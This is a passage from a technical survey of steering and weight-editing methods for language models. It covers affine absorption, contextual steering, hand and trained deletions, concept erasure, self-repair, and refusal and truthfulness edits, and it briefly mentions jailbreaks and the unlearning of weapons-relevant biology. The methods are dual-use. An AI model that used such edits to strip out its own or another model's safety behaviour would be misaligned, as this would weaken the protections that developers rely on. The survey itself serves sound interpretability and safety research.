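With a = 0.5, the weight edit halves each write once. Run-time steering that halves the whole stream's component after every layer would halve the early writes repeatedly, so after ten layers the first write would be about a thousandth of its original size. Full ablation avoids this discrepancy because removing a component that is already zero changes nothing.

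Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, describe the same limit for weight changes in general. If x enters an MLP block and the block adds F(x), the stream afterwards is x + F(x). Changing the block's weights alters F(x) but leaves x alone. Steering after the block changes the sum, so it can't easily treat the two parts differently. In one Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the full stream after the block, so an edit confined to the MLP leaves much of the stream unchanged. They found that small weight changes and small activation changes have closely related effects, but each can produce some effects the other can't. Training both together outperformed the better of the two alone by up to 3.8%.

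Later layers can compensate for a change at one layer, so even an exact change may not persist to the output. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) gives this reason for steering at every layer, and it applies equally to editing the weights of a single layer.

### What fits into a weight matrix

A fixed addition can't go into a matrix at all. A matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so no choice of W′ will produce a·d when the input z is zero. Glass and colleagues accordingly say that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into weights. A bias can hold one, however, because a bias is itself a constant addition:

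b′ = b + a·d

A developer can write a fixed steering vector into the weights by changing one bias, because adding a·d to one term of a sum adds it to the total. In this respect, the vector is easier to make permanent than ablation. But some models have no suitable bias. The MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B don't add one, so the developer would have to create it and make sure the software running the model used it.

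Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the general rule. A linear layer can absorb a steering operation precisely when the operation is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector c. If the layer's output was Wz + b, the new weights and bias are

W′ = MW and b′ = Mb + c

For a fixed addition, M is the identity and c is a·d. For directional ablation, M is I − ddᵀ and c is zero. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses a similar scheme to compare methods, and classifies activation steering as a change to b alone. That is correct for adding fixed vectors but not for directional ablation, which changes the matrix.

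Where the steering acts also affects which weights can hold the change. Transformers rescale the stream nonlinearly before each block reads it. If the steering acts just after this rescaling, there is no linear layer immediately before it to absorb the change. The developer can instead put M into the matrices that read the stream next, with W′ = WM and b′ = b + Wc. The rescaling step has adjustable parameters of its own, but they can hold M only if M multiplies each coordinate separately. Directional ablation mixes coordinates unless d lies along just one of them.

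Steering can vary with the input and still satisfy the affine rule. Zhu and Khalili train a quadratic detector to score how strongly an activation expresses a concept, then push the activation in the direction that raises or lowers the score fastest. For a quadratic function, that direction is affine in the activation, so the whole procedure can be written into the weights. The method matched or beat fixed vectors on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. They also prove that scores more complicated than a quadratic can't be handled this way and require software to compute the push while the model runs.

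A rule such as "steer only when a detector's score passes a threshold" also fails the test, because the push jumps from zero to full strength. Run-time steering can use such a rule, which gives it the advantage of leaving unflagged prompts untouched. But the model's neurons are already thousands of small non-linear detectors, and a developer can attach a push to one of them.

### Steering switched on by context

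A neuron's contribution to the stream is aⱼwⱼ, its activation times its output vector. In the weight file, wⱼ is one column of the MLP's output matrix. If the developer replaces this column with wⱼ + c·d, for some number c, the neuron adds

aⱼwⱼ + aⱼc·d

The second term is a steering vector in the direction d with strength aⱼc. The edit does nothing when the neuron is inactive, and its effect grows as the neuron becomes more active. Koltcov and colleagues call this a conditionally activated steering vector.

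Shone and Dunlap used the original output vectors of selected neurons for run-time steering. These vectors worked about as well as those from trained methods.

An edit to a neuron's column takes effect wherever the neuron is active, so it is only as specific as the neuron. Editing the column of the "John" neuron described earlier would act on text about password cracking and on text about the Gospels. The sign of the edit also matters. Shone and Dunlap found that this neuron works only through its negative activations, so adding d to its column would push the model away from d.

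A developer can also edit many columns at once, adding a different multiple vⱼ of the same direction to each. The change to the matrix is then

ΔW = d vᵀ

and for an input z it adds (v · z)d to the stream. This is a rank-one change, like the pieces in adversarial parameter decomposition. It always pushes along d, while v determines which inputs set it off and how strongly.

Steer2Edit, by Sun and colleagues, applies edits of this kind to individual attention heads and neurons. It chooses v so that the edit acts on the inputs for which the component already writes along d. The best choice is proportional to dᵀW, the same row of numbers as in directional ablation. Each edit therefore partially ablates or amplifies what the component writes along d, with a separate strength for each component. A later section compares its performance with that of steering.

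Run-time steering can depend on context in a similar way. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed and calculate the strength from the current activation:

h′ = h + (c · h + c₀)d

The vector c and the constant c₀ are together called a sensing vector. Fixed steering is the special case where c is zero, and directional ablation is the special case where c is −d and c₀ is zero.

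The researchers trained the sensing vector on ten example prompts and answers per task, keeping the model frozen. They tested it on 11 tasks, such as writing C++ code and answering step by step, in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Varying the strength worked better than fixing it in nearly every combination of model and task. It also let them make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative, which they could not do with a fixed strength.

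### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published in November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues put this algebra to a practical test. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. The small model tends to repeat the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra edited 0.016% of the small model's weights, which raised its score on the MATH-500 test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as a new kind of programming, in which a language model reasons about another network's weights and rewrites them directly.

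In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran all eight through the small model, subtracted the average residual stream for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "loop direction" u. The same subtraction produces an ordinary steering vector.

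Astra then changed columns of the MLP output matrices in layers 15 and 19:

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

At α = 1 this is directional ablation of the column. At larger values it goes past zero. At α = 6, a column that used to write an amount s along u writes −5s instead, so the neuron now pushes against looping whenever it is active. Astra tried several versions on batches of mathematics problems:

| Columns edited in each layer | α | Accuracy |
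|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All | 1 | 33% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

The last version became the final edit. A control edit along a random direction scored only 12.5%. Each score comes from a fresh batch of problems, so small differences between rows may be noise, but the gap between ablation and the stronger edits is large. Removing what the two layers wrote along u helped a lot, and reversing it helped more. Reversal may work better because other layers still write along u, and the two reversed layers can offset some of that.

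The edit also raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 21.0% to 62.3%, because loops had been spoiling those answers too. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, so the edit reduced looping but didn't eliminate it.

Koltcov and colleagues object that the experiment didn't compare the edit with random edits of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the chosen direction. Barry reports that an edit in a random direction produced almost no improvement, which partly answers the objection but doesn't control for the choice of 64 columns.

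Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is a simple form of contextual steering in which the direction is the same at every token and the strength is a linear function of the activations there. The formula for ΔW above gives the same result. With vⱼ = −α(u · wⱼ) for the edited columns and zero for the rest, the edit adds (v · z)u at each token, where z is the list of neuron activations. Wang and colleagues compare Astra to a clever researcher applying existing techniques. Two of the four, Hsu and Belkin, had helped develop contextual steering, so they had an interest in the comparison, but the algebra doesn't depend on that interest.

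Treating the edit as steering also made it possible to improve it. Wang and colleagues replaced Astra's choice of strengths with a trained sensing vector, kept the direction, and got a more effective intervention. Barry improved it in another way, by making it smaller. Barry labelled tokens from the model's own output as looping or productive, then had an optimisation program find the smallest v that pushed looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and barely moved productive ones. The resulting edit changed eight columns per layer instead of 64:

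| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Barry's edit, same direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |

Barry's figures for Astra's edit differ slightly from the original ones because they come from a separate run.

The two analyses differ somewhat on how useful Astra's hand-written texts are. Wang and colleagues found them substantially more effective for building the direction than the model's real output. When Barry built the direction from real output, the optimised edit still scored 47.8% on MATH-500, about four points less than with the hand-written texts. Barry's method also fitted new strengths to the new direction, which may have made up for a poorer direction.

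TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* made a small measurement of how selective the edit is, recording the edited neurons on four looping answers and one control. The push was about two to four times larger inside loops than in the rest of the same answer. On this evidence, context changes the strength of the push, but ordinary reasoning still gets a weaker push. When TabbyML ran the edited weights over the recorded loops, the next token became less predictable. The model gave the repeated token a probability below 90% for 15.9% of loop tokens, compared with 0.4% before the edit.

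Astra's edit suppresses looping through a change to the weights. It makes 128 neurons counteract looping and leaves the rest of the mechanism that causes it in place.

### Which differences are real

The practical differences between steering and editing are where the change is stored, which inputs it acts on, whether an operator can adjust it for each request, and who can undo it. Knowing whether an intervention counts as steering or editing does little to predict its effect on a given input.

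| Intervention | Location | Inputs affected | Adjustable per request | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector at run time | Serving software | All, equally | Yes | Anyone who runs the weights |
| Fixed vector in a bias | Weight file | All, equally | No | Anyone with the weights who knows the vector |
| Ablation at run time | Serving software | Those with a component along d | Yes | Anyone who runs the weights |
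| Ablation in the weights | Every matrix and bias that writes to the stream | Those with a component along d | No | Anyone with the original weights |
| Edited neuron columns | A few columns | Those that activate the neurons | No | Anyone with the original weights, or often anyone who knows the edit |

The second and third columns vary independently. A change that acts equally on every input can be made in either the software or the weights, and so can one that adapts to the input. Comparing a fixed vector with an ablation edit therefore tests both differences at once. If the edit does less damage, that may be because it adapts to each input, in which case run-time ablation would have done just as well.

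Translating a weight edit back into a fixed vector is also inexact. *First-Order Steering* (2026) shows that a small weight change shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the input, and that the best fixed vector is the average shift over a set of examples. In the two-dimensional example, ablation subtracted 2d from one input and 0.8d from the other, so the best single vector subtracts 1.4d from both. This leaves the first input with a component of 0.6 along d and the second with −0.6, whereas ablation left both with zero.

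The last column of the table depends partly on what an attacker has access to. If the developer has already published the unedited model, anyone can use that instead of the edited one.

If the original weights are unavailable, whether the edit can be undone depends on its strength. Astra's formula multiplies each edited column's component along u by 1 − α. At α = 6 the factor is −5, so someone who knows u and which columns changed can divide that component by −5 and restore the old weights, apart from rounding errors. At α = 1, which is full ablation, the factor is zero and the component can't be recovered this way. This is the only strength that destroys information in the matrix. Even then, further training may restore the behaviour in a different way.

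### One direction, four tasks

All these methods depend on d representing the behaviour the developer wants to change. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a direction has one meaning. The hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. It usually comes with the further ideas that a longer vector means more of the concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

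Hewitt tested both by training steering vectors to produce particular effects. In one experiment, a single vector applied at four different strengths steered a language model towards a different task at each strength, and only that task. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In the other experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

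Hewitt found these vectors by training them, and a direction found by subtracting averages, as Astra's was, might behave more simply. Hewitt replies that averages in spaces with so many dimensions are odd too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who thinks some vectors are more "natural" should define the term. He accepts that some directions may be linear. The experiments show that the later layers can respond to a direction in very different ways at different strengths. But they add vectors from outside, so they leave open whether a model uses one direction for four purposes in its normal operation.

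Hsu and colleagues found that, with a trained sensing vector, even a random direction could steer a model on several tasks, though usually less well than a direction from a detector. They also found that directions learned by two fine-tuning methods steered effectively but detected the relevant concept only slightly better than random directions did. Successful steering along a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour along that direction.

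This matters most when an edit weakens or reverses a component instead of removing it. Halving a component may not halve the behaviour, and reversing it may not produce the opposite. Setting the component to zero avoids having to predict the effects of other strengths, but it also removes anything else the model uses that direction for. Hewitt advises expecting complicated responses to any intervention and relying on strong evaluations. The developer has to check both whether the original behaviour has stopped and what the edited model does instead.

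## Deleting neurons, connections and parts of weight matrices

The simplest deletion is to zero a neuron's output vector, but this removes everything the neuron does. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller or more targeted deletions. Some use training on examples of the bad behaviour to find what to delete. Others calculate it from the model's activations, or design the deletion by hand after working out what part of a weight matrix does.

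### Cutting connections

Li and colleagues cut connections between GPT-2 Small's components to try to stop it from continuing toxic text with more toxic text. The residual stream is a sum, so each attention head receives the output of every earlier head and MLP block as a separate term. Each term counts as a connection, and GPT-2 Small has 11,611 connections.

There are far too many combinations of cuts to try, so the researchers trained a mask. Each connection has a number w between 0 and 1, and the receiver gets

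w·v + (1 − w)·v₀

where v is what the sender wrote and v₀ is a replacement. Every w starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusts the mask to minimise

loss on ordinary text − α · loss on toxic text + λ · penalty for cuts

The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages, and the toxic text came from a 4chan message board. The penalty weight λ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then reduces their number. At the end, the researchers round every w to 0 or 1.

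The search settled on 12 cuts when v₀ was zero and 84 when v₀ was the sender's average output. The two runs weighted toxic text slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap. Zeroing is also more disruptive than substituting the average.

| | Toxicity of continuations (0–1) | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
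| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections set to average | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuning on a similar objective | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The cuts lowered toxicity by 28% and 38% with almost no damage to the model. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxicity, but it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. The model seems to have learned to stop working properly after toxic input, which would cause problems for anyone who quotes an insult in order to discuss it.

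The second column weakens the claim of removal. Li and colleagues define removal as high loss on the unwanted behaviour, but 12 cuts raised the loss on toxic text by only 0.07. Making 84 cuts lowered that loss slightly, even though the model then wrote less toxic text.

The cuts also depend on software at run time, as a steering vector does, because they aren't stored in the weights. The receiving component's matrix multiplies the sum of all the outputs sent to it, so no weight belongs to one connection alone.

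### Training a small change that disables an ability

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to train a limited change into the weights. It freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + s·BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and s is a fixed scale. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers, but with r = 2 the developer trains only 8,000. The trained pair, B and A, is called an adapter. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the developer can permanently add sBA to W. With r = 1, this changes W in the same way as the ablation formula W − d(dᵀW), except that training chooses both vectors.

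Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, used adapters with r = 2 to remove abilities such as translation or moral reasoning. Each training question comes with a correct and an incorrect answer, and training shrinks the gap

log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

towards zero. Asked to translate "hello" into French, the model should end up finding "bonjour" and "adios" equally likely. To protect everything else, the researchers also run general text through the model and penalise the size of whatever the adapter adds. The adapter therefore learns to contribute almost nothing outside the target task.

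On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter was compared with eight methods that first locate the important components and then add noise to them. Each method could change only ten components. The difference was largest on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Adding noise to the components picked by causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 11.1 to 104 and cut the average score on 24 other tasks from 0.50 to 0.04. The adapter lowered accuracy by 43 points, with perplexity at 11.2 and the average score on the other tasks at 0.49.

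On the other four tasks, the adapter lowered accuracy by 20 to 28 points. These figures are rough because each task was tested on only a tenth of its 200 to 400 examples, so a 20-point drop amounts to four to eight questions. On common-sense reasoning, the adapter's lead over the best noise method was three points, or about one question. The evidence that the adapter does little damage elsewhere is stronger, because it comes from about 50 questions from each of the 24 tasks. The comparison with noise also favours the adapter because only the adapter was trained to preserve other abilities.

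Adapters with r = 2 worked more consistently than those with r = 1, 4 or 8. Fu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that an ability occupies only a few dimensions of the weights, though they acknowledge that these two dimensions may not be the only or the smallest representation of the ability. But a small change can disable a large mechanism, for instance by disrupting one input it depends on, so the size of the adapter is weak evidence of the size of the mechanism. Making two answers equally likely also doesn't mean that the model has lost the information that distinguished them.

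### Rewriting one piece by hand

A developer who knows what a piece of a matrix does can edit that piece without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) on their four-layer model. Several pieces of one MLP output matrix responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers changed the output of one of these pieces so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

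For a piece uvᵀ, which responds to the pattern v and writes u, the edit was

W′ = W − uvᵀ + u′vᵀ

The first subtraction deletes the piece. The last term restores the same detector with a new output, u′, which is the direction towards the token "o" with its sign reversed, because this piece's activation is negative on emoticons. The edit therefore combines a deletion with a steering vector that emoticons activate.

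For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" after an emoticon's first character and change nothing else. They measured off-target effects as KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon character and across the whole dataset, leaving out the tokens where the piece mattered. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller off-target effects than the hand edit on both measures, while those trained on 10 did so only on the neighbouring tokens.

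Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. They also used the first editing technique they tried, and a later layer sits between the edit and the output, which may add to the side effects. Even so, the result with ten examples suggests that a hand edit might be worth the effort when examples of a harmful behaviour are scarce. Li and colleagues say that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, are difficult and expensive to collect.

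Deleting a piece can also be selective. In the same four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey subtracted individual pieces that handled CSS, including one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. The model's predictions changed on CSS but not on other languages.

### Deleting the weights behind memorised text

Language models can recite passages from their training data word for word, which is a problem when the passages are private or under copyright. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this recitation without needing a list of the memorized passages.

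Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss rises steeply in a few directions, because a small disturbance is enough to spoil the recitation. But those directions differ from passage to passage, so over a large body of text they average out to nearly flat. Directions that many texts rely on stay curved. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore hit memorised passages hardest. The procedure for each matrix W is:

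1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens and record the matrix's inputs, along with the gradients at its output. A gradient gives the effect on the loss of a small change in that output.
2. Find the main directions of the inputs, v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Do the same for the gradients, giving u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The curvature of each piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
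4. Keep the most curved pieces until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set every other Cᵢⱼ to zero.

The researchers applied this to two matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public, and kept 60% of the curvature. Given the openings of passages it had memorised, the model completed 99.9% of them exactly before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, which trains on a list of memorised passages, only reduced the figure for these quotations to 60.0%, so the curvature edit generalised much better to untargeted text. The researchers still needed some known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

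It is less clear how much of this is due to curvature. A cruder method, which splits a matrix into pieces by singular value decomposition and deletes the smallest, got 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version of the model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for the cruder method.

The edit also raised perplexity on general text from 19.04 to 22.84. Merullo and colleagues measured which abilities suffered:

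| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Facts that appear often in training data survived better than rare ones. Recall of countries' largest cities barely changed, but recall of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Arithmetic and rare facts apparently depend on the same kind of narrowly used directions as memorised passages do. Because the edit removes rarely used material in bulk, it is a poor tool for deleting a particular memory, such as one person's address.

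The researchers also edited an image classifier, where it was easier to see what the model had learned besides the memorised answers. They had given 10% of its training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorisation. The edit reduced the share of these images that received their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of them, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. It had evidently learned a general way to recognise these images, which the memorised labels had been overriding.

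### Erasing a concept from the activations

Sometimes a developer wants to stop later layers from using a concept, such as a person's gender. *LEACE* (2023) edits the activations so that, provably, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, as measured by any of the usual training losses. (A linear classifier adds up the activation's numbers with fixed weights.) The paper proves that this is equivalent to making the average activation the same for every value of the concept.

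Directional ablation can also meet this condition. If d is the difference between the average activations for two groups, removing the component along d makes the averages equal. *LEACE* achieves the same with the smallest possible average change. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − d(w · (x − m))

where m is the overall average. Ordinary ablation uses d both to measure the concept and to remove it. Here a second vector, w, does the measuring and takes account of how the activation's numbers vary together.

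Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with average 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The groups differ on average only in the first number, so d = (1, 0). Ablation sets the first number to zero, which turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). The formula uses w = (1, −0.8) and gives (0.8, 1) instead, replacing the first number with the best linear guess from the second. Both operations make the group averages equal, but the formula preserves more of the original activation. The operation is affine, so a developer can often write it into the weights.

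*LEACE* tested this on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the profession classifier's success rates for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining that classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158.

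This may be because the guarantee covers the averages over all biographies. Among nurses alone, the averages for women and men can still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this overall guarantee from one that holds within each category of the task. It also notes that a linear score can still tend to rank members of one group above the other even when the averages are equal.

Erasing a concept from a whole language model means repeating the edit at every layer. Each edit has to be fitted on activations that the earlier edits have already changed, because otherwise some of the concept may survive. *LEACE* did this for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions instead had no effect, so the damage came from losing the grammatical information. A cruder erasure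 method raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 for guessing from word frequencies alone. Using only the cruder method would have led to a large overestimate of how much the model relies on parts of speech.

The guarantee doesn't extend to non-linear classifiers, and the later layers of a transformer are themselves non-linear. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applied the *LEACE* edit to the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, for three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A small neural network trained on the edited activations still predicted the concept 18.6 points better, on average, than always guessing the most common answer. The linear edit was enough for sycophancy but not for gender or safety.

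Their own method, MANCE, trains such a network. For each activation, it finds the direction in which the network's prediction falls fastest and removes part of the activation's component along that direction. It repeats this process, training a new network every eight rounds. These edits can easily damage other information, so MANCE restricts each one. It looks up the most similar activations produced by natural text and allows only short movements along the directions in which those activations vary. The idea is that activations from real text fill only a small region of the space, so an edit that stays inside that region should disturb less.

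The best version of MANCE left an average of 0.0 points of leakage when allowed to lose at most three points of accuracy on a second, related concept. It stayed within that limit in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. A version without the restriction left 9.8 points of leakage and stayed within the limit in only 30 combinations. In 80 further tests on images, MANCE again offered a better trade-off than earlier methods.

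These results are less certain than a proof. Avitan and colleagues used the test data to choose the best stopping point for each iterative method, which favors those methods over the one-step *LEACE* edit. They measured damage only to the concepts they had labels for, and a different kind of classifier might still recover the erased concept. MANCE needs a new search for similar activations each time, so it can't be written into a weight matrix as the linear edit can.

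### Why deleting the right part can fail

A behaviour can remain after a developer deletes the part of the model that produces it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even though the models had been trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a model at each training step and so trains the remaining parts to compensate.

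Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect after removing single heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the score of the correct next token. If the head had been adding 0.5 to that score directly, the score falls by 0.5 when nothing compensates. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

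For many heads in the later layers of several model families, the rest of the model compensated when the head was deleted. This repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

Part of the repair needs no backup component. Before the final matrix turns the residual stream into scores, the model divides the stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution to the scores grows. If the correct token's score was 15, an increase of 2% adds 0.3, which would account for all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may explain about 30% of self-repair. The effect depends on how the head is removed. For one head in a small model, zeroing its output increased the scaling on every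 token they examined, compared with about 91% of tokens when they substituted output from unrelated text.

Some of the remaining repair comes from a few neurons in late MLP blocks that normally write the opposite of what earlier components wrote. Deleting the head removes some of the output these neurons counteract, so they write less in the opposite direction. Different neurons do this on different prompts, so a developer can't simply delete them too.

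Rushing and Nanda measured ordinary next-token prediction, and harmful behaviours may recover more or less than it did. But rescaling affects good and bad behaviour alike. If several components push towards a harmful answer, deleting one can immediately strengthen the others, without retraining.

A true duplicate is a different problem because it can do the whole job alone. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their decomposition could miss duplicates, and they devised a test for them. They delete a piece from the full model and, separately, from a stripped-down version containing only the pieces the decomposition found. If the deletion impairs the stripped-down version but barely affects the full model, something the decomposition missed is probably doing the same job.

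They checked the test on a toy model trained to copy a number. During training, they randomly disabled each of its two attention layers so that both would learn the task. The decomposition missed many of the duplicates, and the test detected this. The test found no sign of missing pieces for the Python snippets described earlier, but it gave preliminary evidence that some were missing for CSS.

The test works only when the duplicate compensates almost completely and the piece has a measurable effect in the stripped-down version. Only a small fraction of pieces meet both conditions, so a clean result provides only weak reassurance.

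Methods that train on the behaviour itself, such as the connection mask and the adapters, have an advantage here because they run the whole model at every step. If a backup mechanism keeps the behaviour going, the training objective is not met. But a backup that activates only on inputs not used in training would go unnoticed.

### Zeroing a feature and pushing it below zero

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried a deletion that had no effect. They wanted to remove biology knowledge relevant to weapons from two small Gemma models, and tested for it with multiple-choice questions. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so that lucky guesses wouldn't count as knowledge.

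In one model, they picked a sparse-autoencoder feature that responded to text about evolution and natural selection. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model gave the correct option, A, a probability above 0.99. They then fixed the feature at a series of values wherever it was active:

| Value of the feature | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change |
| −5 | Very little change |
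| −10 to −15 | A starts to lose probability to C |
| −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 0.99 |

The feature's highest value on the test questions was 10.88, and the researchers had to push it almost twice as far in the opposite direction to change the answer. Randomly chosen features that were active on the same question either didn't remove the knowledge or caused large side effects.

The zero result has at least two explanations. The model may not use the feature to answer this question, or it may have the same information elsewhere, including in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In either case, removing the feature would not make the model forget. Setting the feature to a large negative value is counter-steering. It adds a strong push in the opposite direction, which can outweigh the knowledge wherever it is stored but does not remove it.

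The answers after the push fit this reading. The model became almost certain of C, whereas a model that had forgotten the fact should spread its guesses over the four options. It answered wrongly for 19 of the 24 orders of the options. Farrell and colleagues point out that replacing knowledge with a consistent wrong answer is different from destroying it.

They also tested whether the direction of the push mattered. They still pushed only when the biology features were active, but along the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much less well in the newer model but just as well in the older one, which suggests that in the older model, detecting the topic and disrupting the activations was enough. Pushing several features at once in the newer model lowered scores on the biology questions about as much as an established fine-tuning method did, but it harmed performance on unrelated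 subjects more.

Astra's edit of the small Qwen model showed a milder version of the same pattern. Zeroing the looping direction helped, and reversing it helped more.

When trying to remove a mechanism, it is therefore worth setting a part to zero before trying any negative value. If zeroing the part stops the behaviour, as it did for the Python snippets, the part was necessary for that behaviour, at least on the inputs tested. If only a negative value stops it, the developer has found a useful place to intervene, but the mechanism is probably still there.

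## Edits and steering compared on the same behaviour

Steering and weight editing both have a strength setting. Raising it usually produces more of the wanted change, up to a point, and more damage to the model's other behaviour. A claim that one method beats the other therefore tells us little unless the researchers compared them at equal damage, or measured both effect and damage over a range of strengths. The comparison also depends on how good the steering was. A fixed vector at one layer is easy to set up but often easy to beat. Steering at many layers, or with a strength that depends on context, is usually harder to beat.

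### Steer2Edit and steering for refusals, truthfulness and shorter reasoning

Steer2Edit, published in February 2026, starts from ordinary steering directions, which Sun and colleagues find by subtracting averages, one direction d for each attention block and each MLP block. Instead of adding d to the block's output at run time, Steer2Edit changes individual attention heads and neurons, each by an amount that depends on how well its average output lines up with d. If g is the cosine between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite), the strength of the change is

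λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The developer chooses ρ and α; with ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the cutoff ρα is 0.2. A component with g = 0.1 is below the cutoff, so it stays unchanged. A component with g = 0.3 gets a strength of 0.5, which amplifies what it writes along d. One with g = −0.3 gets a strength of −0.5, which weakens what it writes against d.

Sun and colleagues tested three behaviours, each in two models of 2 to 8 billion parameters: refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, preferring true answers to plausible false ones, and reasoning more briefly. They measured damage by accuracy on unrelated tasks such as mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. They compared the edit with three kinds of steering. One added a vector at every layer, over a range of strengths. The other two acted on a single layer a third of the way through the model, and one of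 these adapted its intervention to the activation.

At matched accuracy on the unrelated tasks, the edit beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusals, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. Further tests on refusals show what these averages can hide:

| Model | Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
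| | Steering of selected units, gentler | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| | Steering of selected units, strongest | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| | Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| | Steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| | Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| | Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
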